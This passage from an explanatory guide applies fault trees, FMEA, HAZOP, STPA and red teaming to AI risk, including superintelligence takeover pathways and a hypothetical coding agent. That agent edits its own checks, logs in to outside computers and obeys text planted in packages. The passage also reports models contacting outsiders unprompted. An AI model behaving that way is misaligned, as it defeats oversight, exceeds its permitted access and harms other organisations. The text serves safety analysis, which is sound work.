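*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies the method to a far larger outcome. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model, ASI-PATH, covers only superintelligence that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which people build a "seed" AI, which builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. Barrett and Baum leave open what counts as a catastrophe, but they assume, without endorsing the view, that human loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe.

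The top of the tree has two branches under an AND gate, and each branch has three conditions under another AND gate.

| Branch | Conditions, all of them necessary |
|---|---|
| The ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world | Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence; people create a seed AI; containment fails |
| The ASI uses its advantage unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail; it does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it |

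Down to this level, ASI-PATH is a chain of six conditions, much like Carlsmith's chain of premises. Below this level, it differs from Carlsmith's chain because most of its gates are OR gates.

A seed AI could have a new design or copy a human brain. The new designs include an AI with general human-level intelligence, one that is poor at most things but very good at AI research, and one based partly on the brain. The whole-brain copy has its own AND gate because it requires all three of scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum also include catch-all nodes for seed AIs and designs they have not thought of.

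Containment includes limits on an AI's self-improvement and restrictions on an AI that is already superintelligent. The limits could fail in a fast or a slow takeoff, and either kind of takeoff could come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. The restrictions could fail because nobody used any or because the AI escaped from them. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits "or" the restrictions fail, but their next sentence requires both failures, which would be an AND gate. AND makes more sense, because an AI that never takes off cannot escape as a superintelligence. If each part independently fails half the time, containment fails 25% of the time under AND and 75% under OR.

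With an AND gate at that point, the first branch alone has 84 combinations, because there are seven routes to a seed AI, six kinds of takeoff and two ways for the restrictions to fail. That number greatly overstates the diversity of the mechanisms, since three of the seven routes are catch-alls and many of the combinations differ only in a label such as "hardware quality".

The tree divides human attempts to make the AI's goals safe into three lines of work: mathematical proof before launch, training of the goals during takeoff, and anything else. Each could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each of these failures could come before or during takeoff, which makes 30 entries at the bottom of the tree. The entries don't specify mechanisms, but an analyst could use them as prompts and ask, for instance,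 how an adversary might interfere with goal training during takeoff.

Barrett and Baum also draw a version of this part of the tree organized by safety measure, with gates labelled "AND/OR?". They did not know whether safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction and other measures are alternatives or whether an AI needs all of them. If they are alternatives, the AI becomes unsafe only when every measure fails, which calls for an AND gate. If the AI needs them all, one failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. With four measures that each fail half of the time, independently, the chance of failure is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Refining the individual probabilities could not make up for choosing the wrong gate, so Barrett and Baum were right to show the uncertainty in the diagram.

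They attach five interventions to the tree:

| Intervention | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Review boards for risky projects | Each way of creating a seed AI; superintelligence built without restrictions |
| Encouragement of safety research | The 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals fail |
| Enhancement of human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | Slow takeoffs, during which enhanced people might keep up |
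| Confinement, meaning limits built into the AI's hardware or software | Escape by a superintelligence |
| Enforcement, in which some AIs stop others | Escape by a superintelligence |

Each intervention has a separate arrow to each basic event it affects, because it may work better on some events than on others. For example, a review board could probably find a large brain-copying laboratory more easily than a network of AIs that grows out of existing systems. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to any of these events or effects.

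### Two experts in one tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned probabilities to the top of the tree. They found that the published arguments of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel differ on three of the six conditions, and estimated the probability that each man's position implied.

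| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6: an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to strike | 0.5: it will reveal bad values before it can lie convincingly | 10% |
| Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9: human values are very hard to give to an AI | 0.4: they are harder to learn than most concepts, but learnable | 30% |
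| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95: it will protect the goals it already has | 0.5: superintelligent minds may converge on shared values | 90% |

The three researchers set the weights by their own judgement of who is right. With the other three conditions set to 1, Bostrom's numbers give a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's give 10%. Their weights give an estimate of 25%, and equal weights give 26%.

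Baum and colleagues warn that these figures are mainly for illustration. They had no justification for setting the other conditions to 1, and they think the creation of a seed AI is far from certain, so 25% is probably too high. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong.

The comparison is more useful than the totals. Bostrom's estimate is about five times Goertzel's, and the tree splits this gap into factors of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human efforts at safe goals and 1.9 for the AI's own goals. If these readings of the two men are fair, they should spend little time arguing about whether an AI could fool its makers, because containment accounts for the smallest part of the gap.

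Averaging each condition separately also assumes independence. Someone who thinks one of the two must be right about everything, with even odds, should average the totals instead, which gives 31%.

All of these numbers come from the six conditions joined by AND. The calculation does not use the OR gates further down the tree, which make ASI-PATH more than a chain.

Baum and colleagues then use the model to examine confinement. Cutting an AI off from the world makes containment more likely to work. But it may also leave the AI with less human behaviour to learn from, which makes attempts to give it safe goals more likely to fail. If strong confinement lowered the chance of failed containment from 0.6 to 0.4 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8, the product would rise from 0.30 to 0.32, a slight increase in risk. Barrett and Baum's original diagram has no arrow from confinement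 to goal safety, so a reader would see only the benefit. Barrett and Baum did say that their arrows were illustrative and that an intervention could affect other parts of the tree.

### Event trees and bow ties

Unlike a fault tree, an event tree moves forward from an initiating event, branching at each safeguard or response depending on whether it works. After the agent reaches the outside computer, the tree might branch on whether the monitor raises an alert in time, whether the engineer halts the run before a file changes, and whether the other company restores the file before it loses orders.

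Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a timely alert comes in 60% of incidents and the engineer halts the run in time in half of those. That stops 30% of incidents. If the other company restores the file quickly in half of the rest, the remaining 35% of incidents end in lost orders. Multiplying this by the 5.9% from the fault tree gives about a 2.1% chance of lost orders in a month.

Event trees can also organise uncertainty about the future. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) contains one with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which an intellectual breakthrough could make superintelligence possible. The chapter also has a smaller fault tree, with an OR gate for the possibility that people could build a superintelligence directly, without a self-improving seed. ASI-PATH, also by Barrett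 and Baum in 2017, lacks this gate, so the two fault trees have different minimal cut sets.

A bow tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at a shared central event. Causes are on the left and consequences on the right, with preventive barriers before the event and mitigating ones after it. A complete path from one side to the other is called a risk pathway. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow tie with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" as the central event. The causes include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, and the preventive barriers include red teaming and limits on computing power. On the right, the AI acquires new resources and pursues its own goals unless an international shutdown or some other response stops it.

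The fault tree format is simple enough for people with no training in it. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in AI agents, describes a session in which each participant places a risk in the centre, adds its technical and non-technical causes, and explains what the team did about each cause and what it gave up to do so. Participants choose a risk they have already tried to reduce. That suits a study of current practice, but a company looking for new failures should start with a risk that nobody has worked on.

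The calculation above treated the two sides of the bow tie as independent, which is a weakness of bow ties in general. Branch B happens only when nobody checks the agent's requests. If the engineer who should have checked them also answers alerts, nobody will halt the run either, and the chance of lost orders after a login through Branch B rises from 35% to 50%.

### A bow tie with numbers for loss of control

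A preprint from June 2026 attempted a full calculation of the probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070. It starts with six threats, among them power-seeking, deceptive alignment and malicious misuse, and gives each a probability between 10% and 20%. It multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of two or three barriers, then adds up the results. For deceptive alignment, this is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a range, gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

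That interval is far too narrow for such an uncertain subject, because each input varies independently and high and low draws mostly cancel out. Someone who is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about all of them. The total is about 4% if every input is at the bottom of its range and about 30% if every input is at the top.

The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently, as the preprint acknowledges. If the barriers against each threat instead fail together as often as their probabilities allow, the total rises to about 38%, with no change to any individual input. The skipped review had the same effect on a much smaller scale.

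The inputs are weak. Many of the barrier values have no direct source and, according to the notes, were inferred from general statements in the literature. The starting value for power-seeking draws on a survey's median estimate of extinction risk, which already reflects what respondents thought about safeguards. The preprint presents the agreement between its result and expert estimates as support, but some of those estimates were used to calculate that result.

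It also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, supposedly for cases in which humans have already lost control, and concludes that mitigation is usually effective. The calculation provides no evidence for that conclusion. By the stated formula, the score includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six overlapping consequences.

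These errors are fairly easy to find because the preprint lists its inputs and formulas. The 12.8% estimate would have been harder to criticise without them, but no more reliable.

### Outcomes, loops and dependence

A fault tree covers only the causes of the outcome at the top. The tree for outside computers doesn't include the agent deleting the company's own backups, or passing its checks by editing them. Analysts need a separate tree for each failure mode, so they have to think of the failure modes first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which sets out the aspect-based framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, calls a complete list of AI harms intractable because there are so many possible pathways.

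Some harms are hard to define as the top event of a fault tree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses catastrophe as requiring both a mechanism that produces very large effects and inadequate safeguards against it, which suits a fault tree. But the paper concentrates on acute or spreading catastrophes and notes that gradual, permanent disempowerment may involve no discrete catastrophe. If there is no moment at which control is lost, there is also no event to place at the centre of a bow-tie diagram.

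Fault trees also cannot represent loops, because an event in a fault tree cannot be one of its own causes. In the example of the game about the agent, extra overnight runs led the engineer to raise the alert threshold. If the quiet nights that followed persuaded the company to run still more agents, the threshold would go up again. The analyst has to cut this loop somewhere and draw only one pass through it. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks, a more flexible way to represent dependent causes, cannot contain loops either.

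Feedback loops are likely to matter more once AI agents work on the systems that supervise them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the danger that people at an AI company can no longer audit, reverse or halt a coding agent's changes in time. Those changes may affect the company's evaluation and deployment processes, so the agent could weaken the check that would have caught its next mistake. A fault tree drawn before the change would still show that check as intact.

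The dependence between events is the hardest part to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. The agent's tree has five basic events, so a careful analyst would ask whether the events in each of the ten pairs tend to occur together. Hardly any company has enough incidents to answer this from data for even one pair, so people usually guess or assume independence.

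Even without data, it is worth asking of every AND gate whether one cause could satisfy all the conditions beneath it. Someone who remembers last year's skipped review may recognise the single-event cut set within a few minutes, and the company can then assign a different person to each safeguard before anyone has estimated a probability.

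## Checking a system part by part: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

To draw a fault tree, analysts must already know which failure they want to explain. When they don't, they can start from a description of the system. They list its parts or actions and check each one against every guide word on a short list (fixed prompts such as "not provided" or "too late"). Ten actions and seven guide words make 70 questions, and the team must answer them all, even those that seem silly.

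The routine makes up for weak recall. The mechanics and students who listed causes of car trouble each thought of about one possible cause in six, and people planning a test of the coding agent might do no better. They would think of the network filter, but few would ask whether an engineer could do harm by stopping the agent. A row for the stop command in the table prompts them to ask that question, although they still have to work out the answer.

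### FMEA: one component at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) puts the system's components in the rows. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, give the steps:

1. List the functions of each component.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. Common prompts are no function, partial function, intermittent function and unintended function.
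3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Name the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
5. List the controls that might detect the failure and score detection.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

Four rows for the agent example might look like this. The scores are invented, and a 10 in the detection column means that nobody would notice the failure.

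| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Raises no alert about an outside connection | Nobody halts the run | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Network filter | Lets through a connection to an unlisted address | The agent can reach other companies' computers | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Project files | Contain a working password | The agent can log in elsewhere | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
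| Monitor | Raises false alerts | The engineer stops reading them | 5 | 9 | 2 | 90 |

The detection score has to rise as detection gets harder, or the multiplication makes no sense. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale that runs the other way, with the top score for failures that people are most likely to detect, and so does *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). On such a scale, the silent monitor would score 3 for detection instead of 8, and its total would drop from 224 to 84 because nobody would notice the failure.

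Even with the right scale, the product is a crude guide. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. A disaster that scores 10, 2 and 2 has the same product, 40, as a nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 4. A sensible team would look at every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

FMEA also considers only one cause for each effect, as Sulaman and colleagues point out. False alerts, in the last row of the table, have the lowest total, but they led the night engineer to mute the alarms, and a muted alarm does as much damage as a silent monitor. The table doesn't connect the two rows. Analysts who want to examine combinations of causes can build fault trees from the failure modes in an FMEA.

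### HAZOP: deviations from what should happen

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended operation of a system. In a chemical plant, for example, a pump might be meant to move 100 litres of acid a minute from one tank to another. A team then considers no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow, and looks for the causes and consequences of each. According to Sulaman and colleagues, the team usually has a leader and five or six people from different disciplines, and often does this while the system is still being planned.

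Apart from "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", the usual guide words include "as well as", "part of" and "other than", and people who study computer systems add "early" and "late". In the agent example, one intention is that the sandbox receives software packages from the package server:

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | No package arrives | The agent looks for the package on other computers |
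| As well as | The package brings something besides code | The agent reads planted text and treats it as an instruction |
| Part of | Some of the files are missing | The program fails its checks, and the agent edits the checks |
| Reverse | Data goes from the sandbox to the server | The agent uploads a package of its own, and other people install it |
| Other than | The package comes from a different computer | A wrong entry in the address list has sent the agent to an outside computer |
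| Late | The package arrives after a long delay | The run takes longer |

The guide word "as well as" leads directly to text planted in a package, which did not come up in the premortem, the scenarios, the game or the fault tree. The reverse flow is also a new failure mode, and it could harm far more people than one changed file. The last row is trivial, as many rows in a HAZOP are.

But a team that had never heard of language models obeying text in their input would probably have responded to the guide word "as well as" with "a virus". The guide word prompts people to consider what else a package might contain, but they can only answer from what they know.

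### STPA: unsafe control without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, covers accidents in which every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals when they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. In Washington State, an anti-theft device disabled rental cars if they moved with the engine off. The cars would not start after a ferry crossing, and the ferries stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA could easily miss both problems, because no component failed.

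STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. The analysts draw who or what gives commands to what, and how each controller learns the result. There are four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the agent, one loss is damage to another company's data. A hazard is that an agent can act on a computer it has no permission to touch.
2. Draw the control structure. Managers decide how many agents run at night. The engineer starts and stops runs and approves requests for access, and learns what is happening from the monitor's alerts. The agent issues commands in the sandbox and reads their output.
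3. Go through every control action and find the conditions in which it would be unsafe.
4. Look for loss scenarios, the reasons why someone might take an unsafe control action or why a correct one might not work.

The third step uses four prompts. This is what they give for one control action, the engineer stopping a run:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The engineer does not stop the run when the agent connects to an outside computer |
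| Provided | The engineer stops the run while the agent is writing to the other company's file, and leaves the file half written |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer stops the run after the agent has changed the file, or restarts it before anyone has closed the gap in the filter |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The run stays stopped for only ten minutes, because a scheduling program restarts it |

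The first entry is obvious, but people rarely think of failures like the second because they assume an emergency stop is safe by definition. The second entry also changes the design, because the engineer needs a way to cut the agent's network access and record what it was doing, as well as a way to kill it. The fourth prompt fits awkwardly because a stop command takes only an instant. It makes sense only when applied to the time during which the run stays stopped.

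In the fourth step, the analysts look for explanations of the late stop. The alert might identify a program but not the run it belongs to, so the engineer stops the wrong agent. The engineer might see the connection and assume that the agent is fetching a package. Or the engineer might stop the agent in time, but a second program that the agent had already started might keep running.

Suppose the monitor sends its alerts in batches every 30 seconds, the engineer needs 45 seconds to find the right run, and the stop takes effect 5 seconds later. The response then takes 50 to 80 seconds. If the agent needs 40 seconds to get from its first outside connection to the changed file, the engineer will be too late every time, even with no muted alarms and every part working as designed. The company can measure all four times in an afternoon.

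### Comparisons of the methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart tried fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The students worked in three groups of seven. After two hours of training, each group used each technique once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. They had two hours per task to write safety requirements for the software, such as keeping a train's doors shut while it moves.

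| Technique | Average share of all requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The groups took about a third longer with STPA than with fault trees but wrote nearly twice as many requirements. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

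The first column of results probably only compares how many requirements the groups wrote with each technique. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of the requirements that each system needed, so they measured each technique against everything the groups had written. The three unrounded averages add up to exactly 100%. If two techniques had led to the same requirement and the total had included it only once, the averages would have added up to more. Either the techniques never led to the same requirement, which would be a strong reason to use all three, or the total includes duplicates. The second explanation seems much more likely.

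The column on requirement types is closer to a measure of diversity, but its categories favour STPA. They came partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, and the STPA instructions pointed students towards those flaws. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage, because each tree explains only one outcome. All these averages seem to come from just nine group reports, three for each technique.

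Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, then compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. This was a qualitative study of one system, and Sulaman had also led the earlier analysis, so some of the similarity may come from what he already knew. Still, the study is evidence that experienced people can find much the same problems with either method.

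The *STPA Handbook* makes far stronger claims. Leveson writes that in all of the many evaluations, "STPA found all the causal scenarios found by the more traditional analyses", along with many more, and took much less time and money. She also reports cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. These cases would be excellent evidence, because a real accident is an independent standard, but the handbook's only support for its claims is a reference to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA.

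The claim about cost also conflicts with the Stuttgart experiment, in which STPA took longest, although experienced analysts might be faster. STPA probably leads beginners to write longer lists. The claim that it finds everything the older methods find rests, for now, mostly on its developer's word.

### Machine-learning products

In interviews in the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues described FMEA and STPA to 30 practitioners who assess the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems at six companies. The practitioners thought the methods could give their work a useful structure but saw the industry's pace as a serious obstacle. These were first impressions, and only two of the 30 were engineers. An earlier study with eight participants, which Rismani and colleagues cite, concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, partly because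 teams had no incentive to use them and underestimated the work.

Researchers have since tried the methods on real products. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied safety-engineering frameworks to the development of text-to-image models. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on an early-warning system built on a simple statistical model, an automated insulin injector that learns from feedback, and a generative model. They chose these cases to see whether different types of AI made different demands on the analyst, and used what they learned to write a guideline for applying STPA to AI.

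The main difficulty is that the diagram shows the model as a single box. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers controllers that learn by trial and error, explains that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a learned policy. In the agent example, analysts can list the agent's commands, apply the four prompts to each, and get good entries such as "The agent opens an outside connection when its checks fail." But the fourth step, explaining why the agent would do so, is much harder than explaining why an engineer would press a button late.

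One response is to replace the parts with properties, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Besides the aspects of the AI system itself, their framework covers impact domains, the areas of life where harm would occur. Assessors move from these broad categories through groups, aspects and clusters to individual hazards, and use three techniques that work rather like guide words:

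- Bottleneck analysis: raise one aspect to its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and look for new harms. If the coding agent became very good at finding software flaws, it could enter the outside computer without the password, so deleting the password would no longer be enough.
- Competence and incompetence: look for harm from the system doing something well and from doing something badly. The agent could log in skilfully, or it could misread the documentation and log in to the wrong computer. It could also do both at once.
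- Interactions: take aspects in pairs and look for harms that neither would cause alone, such as skill at logging in to remote computers together with access to the project's files.

Forty aspects make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest relying on known or imagined threats for combinations larger than a pair. They chose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The individual hazards in the framework are only examples, so assessors have to add those that fit their own system.

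That seems reasonable for a first search. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper, so their opinion is not independent. A better test would be to have two teams examine the same AI system, one with the framework and one without, and compare the hazards they find.

### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Four prompts for each action give up to 80 unsafe control actions, and four types of loss scenario for each of those give up to 320 scenarios. At five minutes an entry, the 400 entries would take one person 33 hours. Filling in a fixed form hundreds of times suits a language model better than brainstorming does,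 and several groups have tried using language models for STPA.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the control diagram of an aircraft's brakes from the *STPA Handbook*, with lists of losses and hazards, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated the results:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
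|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The results in the second row are inflated. The lists in the prompt included hazards from other systems that the handbook uses as examples, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", although the analysis was of an aircraft's brakes. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario need not belong to a particular control action. It should still belong to the system under study. If the 22 are counted as not useful, the share of useful scenarios falls from 98% to 54%.

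That is close to the results of earlier studies, in which at most about half of the output was correct. The 78% figure for unsafe control actions is more believable, since all of those did concern the brakes. The handbook's examples may have been in the model's training data, though, unlike a company's own sandbox.

Error rates also count only the bad entries in the list, not the missing ones. A separate test came a little closer to measuring omissions. GPT-4o was given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and had to decide whether each hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link that the handbook gives. It also proposed links that the handbook doesn't give, and these made up half of its links in the worst of the five systems. On inspection, some of these turned out to be real links that had been overlooked in the handbook.

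*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used the same model to help analyse a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Getting from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but a list of a thousand entries takes days to read. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50, each covering about 23 of the original entries on average.

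Some of the 50 entries were hardly hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Others were useful, such as the assistant recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues did not measure how many entries were wrong, and they designed safeguards for only three of them. When they applied the guide words to their own plan for monitoring the assistant, they found a weakness before monitoring began. An operator who gets too many notifications may stop looking at them.

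An unguided model may also skip combinations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that prevents this by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and prompt. The model must either fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Eight automatic checks then look for vague wording, missing links and similar faults, but an entry can pass all of them and still be wrong.

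Tetteh and colleagues also had trouble telling whether two models agreed. At first their tool reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words helped, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than with a method that compares meaning. Measuring the diversity of a list by its wording will therefore overestimate it badly.

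### Errors in the diagram

The slots guarantee complete coverage only of what is in the control structure, which the model writes freely in this tool. If the model omits a controller, the program creates no slots for it, and the finished table still looks full. People who draw the control structure themselves have the same problem.

In the agent example, the obvious diagram contains the engineer, the monitor, the filter and the agent. It leaves out whoever wrote the documentation that names the outside computer, although that text directs the agent as much as any command does. It also leaves out training. Analysts who draw training as a controller that rewards certain behaviour will soon use the prompt "provided" to identify a reward for passing the checks by any route, but they won't find it with any of the four prompts if they treat the model as a finished component.

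A company can check part of the diagram against last month's logs. Every connection, file and message in them should correspond to an arrow, and any that doesn't is missing from the diagram. The training process won't appear in those logs, so someone who worked on it should review the diagram before the team starts applying the guide words.

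## Red teaming and automated search for failures

A running agent can fail in ways that the system diagram doesn't show, and a red team tries to provoke such failures. Red teaming came to AI from computer security. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

### From a failure to its cause

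Red teamers see a failure first and then have to work out its cause, whereas premortems, fault trees and STPA produce possible causes that someone then has to check to see whether they lead to real failures.

Suppose the company builds an isolated copy of the sandbox, with a decoy machine in place of the other company's computer. It runs the agent 200 times, and the agent logs in to the decoy six times. The logs show which commands the agent used but not why it wanted to log in, so the team changes one thing at a time and repeats the runs. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

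| Change to the setup | Logins in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The documentation no longer names the outside computer | 5 |
| The agent can pass every check honestly | 0 |

If making the checks passable had no effect, each run would still have about a 3% chance of a login, and the chance of no logins in 200 runs would be only 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). The team can therefore be fairly confident that impossible checks cause the agent to leave the sandbox. The drop from six logins to five is too small to distinguish from chance, so the documentation may still contribute.

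Researchers at Anthropic used *Petri* (2025), a tool in which one language model tests another, and noticed that some models placed in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. After reading the transcripts, they wrote down four possible influences and varied each one. Models reported more often when they acted autonomously and less often when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved in the wrongdoing. Ominous hints in the documents had a measurable effect on only two models. Removing the wrongdoing lowered the rate, but some models still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. A brainstorming group might have predicted that an AI would report crimes, but probably not that it would report harmless acts.

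Comparisons like these work best when everything else stays the same. By default, Petri's auditor invents a new environment for each run, and *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes it hard to isolate a cause.

Red teams can also test a hypothesis that is already on a list. One hypothesis from the HAZOP is that text planted in a software package could redirect the agent. A tester can put a harmless instruction in a package and measure how often the agent follows it. The company also needs testers who look for anything it would object to, because they may find failures that aren't on the list. It still needs the targeted tests, since open-ended testers may never think of the package.

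### Human testers and their instructions

Companies recruit testers from their own staff, from outside experts and from the public. *Reality Check* (2025) predicts that experts will find deep vulnerabilities by simulating sophisticated attacks, and that members of the public will find failures in uses that experts may not anticipate. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employee red teamers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. Many exercises also concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, so a tester who only chats with an agent's model will not find a gap in its network filter.

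*STAR* (2024) describes one way to fill some of these gaps. Its organisers recruited testers evenly across demographic groups, employed fact-checkers and medical professionals, and treated personal experience of discrimination as a form of expertise.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul to elicit the same prejudice from language models. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to find bias. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency. Every participant belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show how much outsiders would have missed.

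Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which testers from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other testers did. Testers' backgrounds therefore affect what they count as a failure, as well as how they search for one. In the agent example, the company might invite someone who runs servers elsewhere. That person would object to an unexpected login even if it changed no files, while the sandbox engineer might dismiss it as harmless.

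Instructions also limit what testers find. *Organization Matters* (2025) notes that testers often work from a taxonomy of risks and a threat model (assumptions about who might attack and how). *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current exercises tend to cover "narrow slices of AI risk", such as those that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy.

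*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some testers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while others were given one risk, divided into categories. They had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

They then had a language model act as the tester. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. Using each of the resulting 45 versions, the tester made 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in total. Very general and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm led to fewer.

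The result for examples and definitions is less certain than 22,500 attacks might suggest, because they came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that testers found more kinds of failure, since examples could raise it by encouraging testers to repeat attacks that work, much as the word "bakery" led people to think of other shops. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", which seems right, since a team told to look for psychological harm won't look for unauthorised logins. A company can leave part of the testing time without an assigned topic, and it should publish the instructions with the results.

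### Automated search

Automated red teaming runs in a loop. A generator, usually a language model, proposes a test case, often by altering an earlier one. The system under test responds, and a judge, often another language model, scores how bad the response is. A rule then determines which test cases to keep or build on.

A rule that rewards only high scores can narrow the search, because a single harmfulness score may repeatedly select the same effective family of attacks (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026). For the coding agent, the generator might find that impossible checks cause trouble and then write a thousand variations on them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines this narrowing in attackers that learn as they go and recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

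One remedy is quality-diversity search, which looks for test cases that are effective and different from one another. Its best-known method, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015 and stores test cases in an archive, a grid of categories with at most one test case per cell. An archive for the coding agent might look like this, with invented scores from 0 to 10:

| What the agent meets | Edits its checks | Interferes with the monitor | Logs in to an outside computer |
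|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that it cannot pass | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Ambiguous documentation | 1 | Empty | 6 |
| Text planted in a package | 4 | Empty | 8 |

Adapted to language models, each round has four steps:

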